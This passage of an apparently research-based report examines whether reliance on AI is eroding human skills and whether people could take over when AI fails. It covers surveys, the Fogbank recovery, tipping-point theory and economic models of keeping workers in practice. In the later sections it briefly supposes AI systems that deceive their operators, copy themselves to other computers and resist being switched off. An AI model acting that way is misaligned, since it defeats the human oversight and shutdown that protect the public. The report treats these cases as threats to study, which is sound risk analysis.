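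Less is known about how well employers train the beginners they do hire. In a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 70 senior executives, 53% reported that junior staff were developing more slowly (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026, *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*). Juniors used to learn by doing research, drafting and debugging, much of which AI now does. One executive expected new recruits to handle work that previously went to people with five to ten years' experience. These are executives' impressions, and BCG did not test any junior staff.

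### Worry about lost skills

Surveys of workers and managers are the weakest evidence, because they measure what people believe about skills. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 77% of American doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI, though patients have little way of knowing whether their doctors could manage without it. Wolters Kluwer sells medical reference tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

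Its survey is more useful for showing how fast AI use is growing. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* reports that the share of doctors using AI several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in March 2026, and the share of nurses rose from 16% to 32%. The 2026 survey covered 355 clinicians, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increase is large.

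Doctors worry much more about other people's skills than about their own. In an American Medical Association survey described in Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026*, 88% had some concern about skill loss and 70% worried about current students and trainees. Only 28% were concerned for themselves, though the figure was 35% among early-career doctors. They may be right that never learning a skill is a greater danger than losing one, but they may also be overlooking their own decline.

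Managers report similar concerns. Half of the 70 executives BCG surveyed said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a material threat within three to five years. The executives considered judgement and decision making the skill most at risk. In *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that 52% of 510 managers responsible for staff and training thought AI was degrading skills such as communication and collaboration. BCG advises companies on managing their staff, and General Assembly, which published the second survey, sells training, so both could gain business from the problem they describe.

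The two surveys also differ on which skills are at risk. The executives BCG surveyed considered empathy and active listening relatively safe, while General Assembly's respondents saw communication and conflict resolution getting worse. If managers were observing a clear decline, one might expect them to agree more closely on what was declining.

### Reasons to doubt a general decline

Many people still use AI too little to lose much skill through it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December 2026. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) examined 756 occupations using exposure scores from Anthropic's data on how people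 use Claude. The median score was zero, and only 67 occupations scored above 0.30 on a scale that runs to 1.

These averages can hide heavy use in particular jobs. The Census figure was above 60% for computing and publishing firms. In BCG's survey of more than 11,000 workers in 14 markets, 74% of non-managerial white-collar staff used AI regularly, up more than 20 percentage points in two years. Among all respondents, 47% said they spent more time directing AI than doing the work itself. If that is accurate, many office workers are already getting much less practice, though most cooks and builders are not.

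The most careful evidence that AI has changed less than people expected comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting, law and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's launch. They ruled out average effects larger than 2% on pay or hours two years after the launch.

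Stable pay does not show that unaided ability is stable, because employers pay for what staff produce with their tools. Someone could lose half of a skill and keep the same income as long as the AI kept working. Two other Danish findings are more relevant. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not reduced their staff, so they still had people who could take the work back. Most workers also did much of their work without AI. Even where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff to use them, only 28% of workers used them daily and 19% saved more than an hour a day. But the records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common.

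Workers may also be gaining new skills as they lose old ones. About 17% of the Danish chatbot users in workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output or fitting AI into their team's work. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study, some recruiters expected people who grow up with AI to develop different skills, but some junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of their job without it. Skill at reviewing AI output may help people catch wrong answers, but it is much less useful when the system is down.

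PISA results suggest that some pupils have new skills without all of the old ones. Downes quotes the OECD's finding that almost two-thirds of pupils reached the relevant level in computational problem solving, but only half of all pupils did so and also showed basic proficiency in reading, maths and science. Roughly one pupil in seven could therefore solve problems with a computer but lacked basic proficiency in at least one of those subjects.

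Critics raised a similar alarm in the mid-1970s, warning that pocket calculators would ruin arithmetic for all future generations. They were wrong about mathematics in general but partly right about unaided calculation. Smith and Kabir, writing for Work Shift, say later research generally found that pupils with sustained access to calculators used a wider range of approaches to problems. But studies also found a significant loss of mental arithmetic when schools introduced calculators before pupils had learned the basics.

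Society could accept that loss because calculators, unlike a large AI provider's services, do not all fail at once, so anyone whose calculator breaks can borrow another. Calculators also replaced one narrow skill, whereas AI can replace reasoning, writing and coding together. The history of calculators is a good reason not to assume that every new tool makes people less capable, but it does not show that losing unaided skills to AI would be harmless.

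### Verdict by sector

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that deskilling appears to have begun in medicine, computer science and other fields. That claim goes further than the studies the article describes. Its medical example is the Polish colonoscopy study. Its computing example is Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which tested how well programmers learned an unfamiliar tool, not whether they had lost existing skills.

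| Area | Best evidence | Is unaided ability declining? |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | Results without AI before and after its introduction | Shown at four Polish centres, but the cause is disputed and other studies found no decline |
| Fixed-asset accounting | One company that stopped using its software | Shown at that company, which had used non-AI software for over a decade |
| Pupils' reading and maths | Repeated PISA tests | Shown, but it began before chatbots and AI's share is unknown |
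| Programming | Heavy AI use and an experiment on learning | Likely among beginners, unknown among experienced programmers |
| Office jobs based on textbook knowledge | Falling early-career employment | Likely to leave fewer trained people, but nobody has tested their skill |
| Medicine beyond colonoscopy | Rapidly growing use and widespread worry | Possible, but there are almost no before-and-after tests |
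| Law, banking and public administration | No published before-and-after tests found | Unknown |
| Most manual work | Low exposure to AI | Unlikely so far, at least because of AI |

The likely cases of decline are inferred from how people work and learn with AI. Most experienced staff may have lost little ability so far, because they have used AI heavily for only a year or two.

The unknown cases include services that people could not do without for long. If the human fallback for these services were already getting weaker, people might not find out until an outage.

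## Could the loss become irreversible, and would it matter if AI went wrong?

Even if people could not take over from AI immediately, they might have time to relearn the work. Buffer time is how long a society or organisation can go without a service before serious harm begins. Rebuild time is how long people would need to regain the minimum capacity required. A society can do without an AI system if its rebuild time is shorter than its buffer time. An emergency department may have a buffer of minutes, whereas a company can often finish its accounts a few weeks late. The same loss of skill could therefore cause deaths in the emergency department but only extra expense for the company.

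### A worked example

The team in the fallback ratio example could make 54 units a week without AI. Suppose that customers need at least 50, and that the team's unaided capacity falls by 5% a year as people retire or get out of practice. Capacity would then drop below the minimum after about 18 months. Suppose also that training can restore two units of capacity a month, and that customers can put up with a shortfall for three months.

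| Years of decline | Units people could supply | Shortfall | Months to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 51.3 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 48.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 32.3 | 17.7 | 8.8 |

After about four years, rebuild time exceeds three months. For roughly two and a half years before that, the team could not supply the minimum on the first day of an outage but could still recover in time.

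In this example, the loss is still reversible after ten years. If the AI keeps working, the company can spend nine months retraining people without causing shortages. The danger is that the AI fails before they are retrained, or that nobody pays for the training until it fails.

If customers also needed 5% more each year, the minimum would rise to 52.5 after one year, and the team would already be below it.

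### What makes rebuilding slow

The speed of training is the least certain number in the example, and it would be much lower for beginners than for lapsed experts. If half the teachers have retired, training the same number of people could take twice as long. Training is delayed further if the company has scrapped the equipment people need to practise on. Frimpong adds that workflows and performance targets adapt to an AI system, which makes it hard to return to the old methods even when people remember them.

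People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A student who expects AI to read X-rays within ten years may choose another career, and a hospital that expects the same may fund fewer training places. If the AI turns out worse than expected, the hospital may have to use it anyway because it has too few radiologists. The recent fall in early-career hiring may be an early example, though its cause is unclear.

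### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

If a job depends on tacit knowledge, good records shorten the time needed to rebuild the skill less than one might expect. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear weapons design at the University of Edinburgh, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it.

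Spinardi and MacKenzie interviewed designers at the two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines but still relied on experience to judge which results to trust. MacKenzie writes in *Knowing Machines* that a new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on weapons design and found it impossible.

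In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, said that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. They also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the four years.

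In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons, because if the designers died without training successors, others would have to recreate their knowledge by a process much like the original invention. But some of the designers had a motive to stress how much their work depended on experience, since they were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. As MacKenzie acknowledges, other countries' first bomb tests also all seem to have succeeded, and the physics of simple bombs is fairly forgiving. People may therefore be able to recreate a crude version of a lost technology long before they match the original. This is encouraging for human fallbacks, which only have to reach a minimum standard.

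Losing a skill may not be enough to make the loss permanent. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that to make disarmament as hard to reverse as possible, governments would have to take apart a whole network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and let tacit knowledge erode. By the same reasoning, a society that kept its training colleges, equipment and professional bodies could probably rebuild a skill even after most people had lost it.

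### The recovery of Fogbank

In the 2000s the United States had to rebuild its ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. The government had decided in the early 1990s to stop making Fogbank and dismantle the plant. In 2000 it decided to resume production so it could refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. By then the responsible agency had lost almost all its knowledge of how to make the material, according to a Los Alamos journal described in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

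The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) knew that this was one of the project's greatest risks. It planned to build the new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant and consider a substitute material. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the agency carried out this plan badly, opening the new plant about a year late and not using the pilot plant as intended. The agency spent $69 million trying to fix the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

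The agency and GAO disagreed about how much knowledge had been lost. GAO found that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the experts had retired or left. In its reply, published in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied losing the recipe but accepted that retirements had made the job harder. It had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and said the new material was at least as good as the old.

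The loss was reversible, but recovery took about eight years from the decision to restart. The Navy could wait because it still had its older warheads, but a payment network could not wait that long. The agency also drew on other laboratories and on private companies whose expertise was intact. If many industries lost their skills to the same AI systems, they would have less help to offer one another.

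### Tipping points and the way back

A tipping point is a threshold past which a change reinforces itself and is hard to reverse. The worked example has a minimum of 50 units but no tipping point, because the team's capacity falls by 5% a year both above and below that minimum, and the same training would reverse the decline at any stage.

Researchers have studied tipping points most closely in nature. *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society* (Scheffer, 2009) describes how a lake turns from clear to murky. Fertiliser washing into the lake may have little visible effect for years, because water plants help to keep the water clear. Eventually the water becomes too murky for the plants, and when they die it becomes murkier still. Reducing the fertiliser to its level just before the collapse does not bring the plants back. It may have to fall much further. This difference between the level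 at which the plants die and the level at which they return is called hysteresis.

A profession could behave similarly. Imagine a college that trains people to run a power grid by hand and needs 30 students a year to stay open. When AI reduces demand to 29, the college closes and its teachers find other work. Demand later rises to 35, which would have kept the old college open, but the country still has none because nobody will pay for new buildings and teachers without a reliable 60 students a year.

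Several feedback loops could produce such a threshold. When fewer people have a skill, fewer can teach it. Complacency can also reinforce itself, as it did among the accountants who lost their software. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that poor human oversight could affect the AI too, because developers commonly train models on human feedback.

Other kinds of feedback work against a collapse. A shortage of people who can work without AI may raise their pay and attract recruits, and a frightening failure can prompt new training, as the loss of flight 447 did. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes matters worse and for imagining a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, but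 expect competition to defeat those who try. Nobody has measured which kind of feedback is stronger.

### Could outages give a warning?

A system close to a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small shocks. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain this effect, called critical slowing down, with a simple equation:

dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b)

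To apply it to a fallback, let x be the backlog of work during an AI outage and dx/dt its rate of change. Let a be the normal backlog, b the larger backlog at which staff are so overwhelmed that it grows by itself, and c a constant. If a small shock pushes the backlog slightly above a, the excess shrinks at a rate of about c(b − a). A team with b ten units above a therefore recovers ten times as fast as a team with b one unit above a. As b approaches a, recovery slows towards a standstill.

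Slow recovery can also be seen in ordinary records in two ways. Each day's result looks more like the previous day's, because the effects of one shock have not worn off before the next arrives. Fluctuations also grow as the shocks accumulate. In Scheffer and colleagues' simulation of a harvested animal population, the correlation between one state and the next rose from 0.76 to 0.90 as the population neared collapse, and the standard deviation grew almost sixfold.

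These signs have also appeared outside simulations. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. They saw warning signs more than a year before the food web finished changing.

To look for the same signs in a human fallback, researchers would need records of many small, similar AI outages in one service over several years, with people's output measured about every hour during each outage. For comparison, they would also need a similar organisation that used little AI, equivalent to the neighbouring lake. No such records appear to exist.

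Even good records could mislead. Recovery might slow because a company had cut staff or taken on harder work. Scheffer and colleagues note that the signs can also appear before easily reversed changes. Ecologists have also found sudden collapses that came without any warning. A run of slower recoveries would be a good reason to hold a serious drill, but it would not prove that collapse was near.

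The evidence so far fits a steady decline with no threshold as well as it fits an approaching tipping point. Most studies of unaided skill measure it only twice, such as before and after AI arrived, which isn't enough to distinguish a steady decline from an accelerating one or a temporary dip. This affects how urgently a government should act. If the decline is steady, waiting another year means somewhat more retraining, but if a tipping point is near, the last college teaching the skill could close in that time.

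### Dependence and the power to correct AI

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest argument that dependence on AI could end in catastrophe. They reason that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people leverage, because they can strike, withhold their money or refuse orders. They would lose that leverage if AI did the work and generated the tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in such a future to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

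The loss could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Society as a whole might still drift away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues call the result "effectively irreversible", because the people who wanted to change course would no longer have the means.

Their argument concerns leverage, which people have when institutions need them. Fallback competence is a related idea, but it means being able to manage without the AI. A dismissed tax official who can still process returns by hand has no leverage while the AI works well, because the skill becomes valuable only when somebody wants to switch the AI off. Preserving skills would therefore keep that option open, but would not by itself restore people's influence over companies and governments.

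Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical comparisons. They do not measure how far the process has gone, but they propose possible measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related path, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Whatever set off such an event, it would do more damage if people were poorly prepared to take over from AI.

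Sceptics can accept much of this and still doubt that human fallbacks are the solution. The strength of their objections depends on whether the AI is unavailable, giving wrong answers that go unnoticed, or still working but no longer trustworthy.

### Would a second AI be a better fallback?

When only one AI provider fails, switching to another is usually better than relying on people, because the second system can take over in minutes and work at nearly full speed. Overlapping outages like those of 3 September 2026 are probably much rarer than single ones, so a company might reasonably rely on a second AI for most of its work and keep people ready only for services that cannot wait.

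A second system can also help catch wrong answers, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 2% of loan decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about four of every 10,000 decisions. If they share half of their errors, both will be wrong on at least 100, and comparing their answers will not reveal those cases. When the models disagree, somebody still has to find out which is right.

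If people stop trusting an AI system, the value of replacing it with another AI depends on why they stopped. Evidence that an attacker tampered with one company's model doesn't necessarily give them reason to doubt another company's. But if investigators found that a common training method produced deceptive models, they would have to suspect every model trained that way. A second AI would then be least useful in the situation that most worries researchers who study catastrophic risk.

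### Could unaided people do enough?

Sceptics also object that people without AI could not match what they now produce with it. During an outage, people would only have to provide a minimum level of service, but for some services they may no longer be able to do even that. If a bank now handles far more payments than its staff could ever check, retraining them would not be enough. The bank would need simpler software, many more people or a plan to handle fewer payments.

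People can catch an AI's wrong answers by checking a sample, so they do not have to match its output. They may still be unable to judge answers in fields where the AI knows more than any expert, though they can sometimes check the results instead. For example, an engineer who cannot follow how an AI designed a bridge part can still load the part until it breaks. Human checking gives much weaker protection when results take years to appear, as with a long-term investment plan.

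If people cannot supply even the minimum, switching off an untrustworthy AI becomes very damaging. The objection therefore supports the diagnosis of Kulveit and colleagues, but it also casts doubt on whether training would be enough to solve the problem.

### Would job skills help against a hostile system?

If an AI system had copied itself to other computers and was actively resisting its operators, stopping it would take security specialists, control over the computers it ran on and a way of detecting what it was doing. The sceptics are right that accountants who could keep the books by hand would not stop it. Their objection does not apply to ordinary outages or unintentional errors, in which the AI is not resisting.

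Job skills could still affect whether a government acts before a system becomes impossible to stop. Suppose that switching off a suspect system would cause 100 units of harm, and that leaving it on might lead to a disaster causing 1,000 units. A government minimising expected harm would switch it off only if the chance of disaster exceeded 10%. If a good fallback reduced the harm of switching off to 20 units, the threshold would fall to 2%. The government could then act on weaker evidence, and so probably earlier.

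A fallback would also weaken threats. An attacker who had taken control of the AI running a power grid could demand money or political concessions in return for keeping the power on. There would be less reason to give in if engineers could restore a basic supply by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015.

These benefits depend on someone noticing the danger while people can still switch the system off. If a system deceived its operators until it controlled the grid, the engineers' skills might help the country recover, but only once others had removed the system or cut it off from the equipment.

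## What would keep the fallback alive, and who would pay for it?

People stay able to take over from AI only if they keep doing some of the work themselves, and they usually do it more slowly or less well than the AI would. This costs a company money every day but benefits it only when the AI fails, so letting the fallback lapse can be the most profitable choice. Working regularly without AI, giving trainees access to AI in stages, running drills and paying skilled people to stay in reserve could help preserve skills, but researchers have tested few of these remedies in real workplaces. European law requires human oversight of some AI systems and requires banks to have continuity plans, but it does not clearly require that anyone be able to do the work without AI.

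### A firm's choice over two periods

*Managing the Human Fallback*, by Simrita Singh, Naireet Ghosh and Tinglong Dai, describes the company's choice with a mathematical model. A firm has an AI system that outperforms its worker but sometimes fails, and must decide how much of the work to keep with the worker. The model measures output as the share of a standard workload that gets done correctly. Let a be the AI's output when it works, s the worker's unaided output, p the chance that the AI fails, and h the share of work kept with the worker. The firm's expected output is:

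(1 − p) × [a + d × h × (s − a)] + p × s

The number d, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the worker's involvement pulls output towards the worker's own level. Because s is lower than a, involving the worker reduces output while the AI is working. When the AI fails, the worker does everything and output is s.

The firm's choice also affects the worker's skill in the next period:

new skill = s + (1 − p) × [h × (L × p + E) − E] × (a − s)

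Here L is the rate of learning and E the rate at which unused skill erodes. If the firm leaves everything to the AI, h is zero and skill falls. To keep skill steady, h must equal E ÷ (L × p + E). With the values used in one of the paper's illustrations, L at 0.5 and E at 0.3, the firm must keep 63% of the work with the worker if the AI fails 35% of the time, but 97% if it fails 2% of the time. This illustrates Bainbridge's irony that the most reliable systems leave people the least chance to practise.

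The effect is so strong partly because, in the model, workers learn only if they have both a working AI to learn from and failures to practise on. Someone who did every task by hand beside an AI that never failed would therefore learn nothing. Real workers can presumably also learn from tasks that the AI could have done.

### Why practice rarely pays

Suppose that the AI's output is 0.9, the worker's is 0.6, and the AI fails 2% of the time. The firm gives the worker 20% of the work to do without help, so d is 1. While the AI works, the firm loses 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.059 in output. If the practice raises the worker's skill by 0.1, the firm benefits only when the AI fails in the next period, so the expected gain is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. The gain makes up for the loss only if output during a failure is worth at least about 29 times as much as ordinary output.

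| Chance that the AI fails | Output lost now | Expected gain next period | Value of output during a failure needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.060 | 0.0005 | 119 times the ordinary amount |
| 2% | 0.059 | 0.002 | 29 times |
| 10% | 0.054 | 0.010 | 5.4 times |
| 20% | 0.048 | 0.020 | 2.4 times |

The assumed gain of 0.1 is generous, because with these numbers the model's restrictions keep any rise in skill below 0.06 per period. But if the skill lasted ten periods, the firm would have ten chances to use it, and the figure of 29 would fall to about three.

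The cost also depends heavily on d. In one of the paper's illustrations, d is 0.05, so the worker's involvement barely affects output, and the break-even value falls from 29 to about 1.5. Firms therefore have good reason to look for practice that disrupts output very little. The model does not account for the possibility that people learn less from such light involvement.

### When workers can change jobs

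If workers cannot leave, the firm in the model trains them only as a fallback. It chooses a target level of skill and gives each worker just enough practice to reach it, where possible. The least skilled get the most practice because they have the most to learn and because extra skill adds least to their wages. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm lowers the target. The AI's output when it works does not affect the target, because the firm needs the workers' skill only when the AI fails.

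Firms have another reason to train people who can leave. In the model, two firms pay the same market wage, and workers prefer the job that will make them more skilled, since skill raises their future pay. A firm can attract workers by giving them more of the work. This favours people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and the model assumes that extra skill raises pay most for workers who are already highly skilled. The firm may then neglect the least skilled workers, whom it would have trained most if nobody could leave.

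When workers can leave, more reliable AI can lead firms to involve them either more or less. If the AI fails often, making it more reliable raises the profit on each worker, so firms compete harder to attract workers by involving them. If the AI already fails rarely, making it more reliable reduces what workers learn from being involved, so involvement attracts them less. In the paper's illustration, involvement peaks when the AI fails about half the time. Few firms would rely on an AI that fails that often, so in practice greater reliability seems more likely to reduce involvement.

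A firm can also let its competitor do the training. In one example, two identical firms end up with opposite policies, where one involves its workers fully and the other doesn't involve them at all. Workers can then change jobs and take their skills with them. The firm that did no training earns 7.732 per worker, while the firm that trained its workers earns 7.465, about 3.5% less. The example shows that free-riding is possible, but it assumes that the AI fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so it doesn't show that free-riding is common.

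### When every firm needs its fallback at once

The model leaves out failures that hit many firms at once. If only one bank's AI fails, customers can often use another bank, so society may lose less than the bank does. If every bank's AI fails at once, customers have no other bank to use, and shops and employers that depend on payments suffer too. Output during such a failure could be worth far more than 29 times the ordinary amount, but a bank that kept working would receive little of that value, because it could hardly charge 29 times its usual fee and the shops it kept open would pay nothing extra.

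If output during a shared failure were worth five times its ordinary value to the bank but 50 times to society, practice that breaks even at 29 times would lose the bank money but still be worthwhile for society. The bank might also expect less blame if its competitors had failed too. This reasoning does not justify preserving every skill, because many services can wait until the AI is working again.

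### The augmentation trap

A decision-maker who fully foresees the loss of skill may still choose it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model someone who decides, year after year, how much of a worker's job to give to AI. Let u be the share given to AI, S the worker's skill, M the highest skill the worker could reach, and k the speed of both learning and forgetting. Skill changes at the rate:

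dS/dt = k × [M × (1 − u) − S]

If u stays fixed, skill settles at M × (1 − u). An analyst who gives half of the work to AI therefore ends up with half of the skill they could have had. The worker's output is:

(1 − u) × S + (A + B × S − C × u) × u

A is the boost AI gives regardless of skill, B is how much more useful AI is to skilled users, and C reflects that people delegate the easiest tasks first.

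One of the paper's graphs sets M, B and C at 1 and k at 0.3, and discounts future output by 10% a year. If A is also 1, the best choice is to give AI 12.5% of the work. Output immediately jumps from 1 to 1.11, then declines as the worker's skill fades. It drops below 1 after about seven years and eventually settles at 0.98, with skill at 0.875. The decision-maker knows this in advance but still adopts AI, because the gains in the first seven years outweigh the small, discounted losses that follow.

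Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where AI leaves workers worse off over their whole careers than they would have been without it. In the model, this happens when somebody else chooses how much AI a worker uses, or ignores benefits the worker gets from being skilled. In one illustration, a manager who expects to stay for three years gives AI 26% of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would give it only 14%. The worker's skill ends up about 14% lower under the manager's choice.

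AI that helps beginners more than experts can also split a workforce into skilled and unskilled workers. In another illustration, workers whose skill starts below a third of their potential hand everything to AI and lose all their skill, while those who start above that level use AI little and reach their full potential.

In the model, using AI always displaces practice and never teaches anything, but the customer-service agents kept some of their gains during outages. At the assumed speed of 0.3, a worker who gives up AI takes about 2.3 years to recover half of the lost skill. That may be too slow for lapsed experts, who usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

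*The Capability Transfer* extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In its main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to do work that AI cannot do falls much further, by 41% to 79% between 2035 and 2050. These figures depend on assumed rates and are not forecasts, but they show how a firm could spend years losing much of its expertise before the loss appeared in its accounts.

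### Regular work without AI

Employers could keep some tasks free of AI, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand in suitable conditions. This should help, because occasional practice seems to slow skill loss. But no workplace trial appears to have tested how much AI-free work a programmer or doctor needs to stay skilled.

Employers should also choose which tasks staff do without AI. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who faces three kinds of task: teaching tasks, which build a lot of skill; routine tasks, which build little; and novel tasks, which only a highly skilled person can do well. A low-skilled worker earns 15 by giving a teaching task to AI and only 10 by doing it alone, but doing it alone brings a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled, compared with 5% for a routine task. Because a highly skilled worker earns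 100 on a novel task, the low-skilled worker does best by practising on the teaching tasks and leaving the routine ones to AI. The numbers are only illustrative, but if real work is similar, AI-free hours are wasted when staff spend them on routine tasks.

Employers would need to test staff without AI to find out whether the practice is working. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had used AI did worse alone than their earlier scores suggested, while people who had worked without it later did better than their earlier scores suggested.

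### Answering before the AI does

People could also practise during AI-assisted work by committing to their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. This takes extra time, but the AI can still catch the employee's mistakes.

The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Liu and colleagues' paper on resilience in the AI era describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants. Interfaces that forced people to think harder about an AI's recommendations reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. But the experiment tested how well people used AI, so it doesn't show whether such interfaces help them work without it.

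*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) did test people later without the AI's answers. Researchers randomly assigned 552 American adults to different ways of practising how to check health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, while others looked at the evidence before seeing it. About eight days later, 474 participants returned to judge new claims, with evidence but no AI answers. Those who had looked at the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the AI's answer first, and may have done slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The two methods also differed in feedback and in opportunities to revise an answer, so the study does not isolate the effect of committing to an answer before seeing the AI's.

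The extra step may also backfire when people are rushed. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time tended to write better essays if they first worked alone, while those short of time did better with AI from the start. An employer who demanded an independent judgement without allowing extra time could therefore get worse decisions.

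Feedback may be more promising. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that feedback encouraging learners to reflect on their own thinking led them to ask AI for fewer complete answers and to perform better without it. Offering a reward had neither effect. The study tested learners, so it does not show whether such feedback would preserve the skills of experienced staff.

### Staged access for trainees

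A hospital or law firm could require trainees to handle a certain number of cases alone before giving them AI. Caosun and Aral's model supports this, because in the model trainees who pass the threshold before receiving AI develop their skills fully. The experiments in which beginners learned less from AI that supplied answers also support it. But no published trial appears to have followed trainees through staged access to see how well they later worked alone.

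Tsim and colleagues object that rules for a whole group of trainees are too crude, because a trainee may be ready to use AI for one task but not for another. They want trainees to learn to judge this for each task. But they also cite a study of 157 first-year medical students, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their own performance in simulated consultations. It would be more reliable for supervisors to test trainees on each type of task, but this would take more of the supervisors' time. A tutor that gives hints instead of answers would be a compromise and take less of their time.

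*The Capability Transfer* argues that firms should also give junior staff work that AI cannot do and make them answerable for the results. In its model, firms that don't do this stop producing their own senior staff. But beginners would start with some of the hardest work, so they would need close supervision and would probably make more costly mistakes.

### Drills and paid reserves

Liu and colleagues recommend drills in which an organisation switches off its AI, and rehearsals of what to do when the AI gives poor answers. If staff produce twice as much with AI as without it, a one-day drill with the AI off loses half a day's output, which is only about 0.2% of a working year's.

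But one day a year is unlikely to preserve a fading skill. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis of workplace resilience programmes, which found that the average benefit fell from 0.26 standard deviations soon after training to 0.07 later. These programmes mostly taught people to cope with pressure, not to do a job by hand, so the finding is only indirect evidence that organisations should repeat their drills.

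Some services would need more people during a long AI failure than they could afford to employ all the time. A government or industry could pay reservists to stay in practice. American military reservists traditionally train for one weekend a month and two weeks a year, or about 38 days a year in total. On that schedule, six reservists would train for roughly as many days as one full-time employee works. They would need to spend those days doing the job without AI. No study appears to have tested such a reserve.

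A list of retired staff would be cheaper but would soon go out of date. In March 2020, Britain's General Medical Council gave thousands of former doctors temporary registration to help with the pandemic, starting with those who had left within the previous three years. In a profession that had used AI for a generation, even recent retirees might never have learned to work without it.

### The Navy returns to the stars

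The US Navy is a rare example of an organisation that abandoned a manual skill and later restored it. The skill was celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars, usually with a sextant. The Navy had dropped the training by 2006 because satellite navigation was easier and far more accurate. It brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites.

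A good navigator can find a ship's position to within a mile or two with a sextant. This is much less accurate than satellite navigation, but good enough to cross an ocean. It would be a poor way to enter a narrow harbour, so the sextant meets only some of the Navy's needs for a backup.

The Navy could restore celestial navigation fairly easily because international rules still require merchant officers to learn it, which kept teachers, textbooks and equipment available. The Navy appears not to have published any tests of how well its officers would navigate if the satellites failed. Its experience shows that an institution can bring back a narrow skill, but not that a profession could easily rebuild all the skills that general AI might displace.

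### Practice can harm people too

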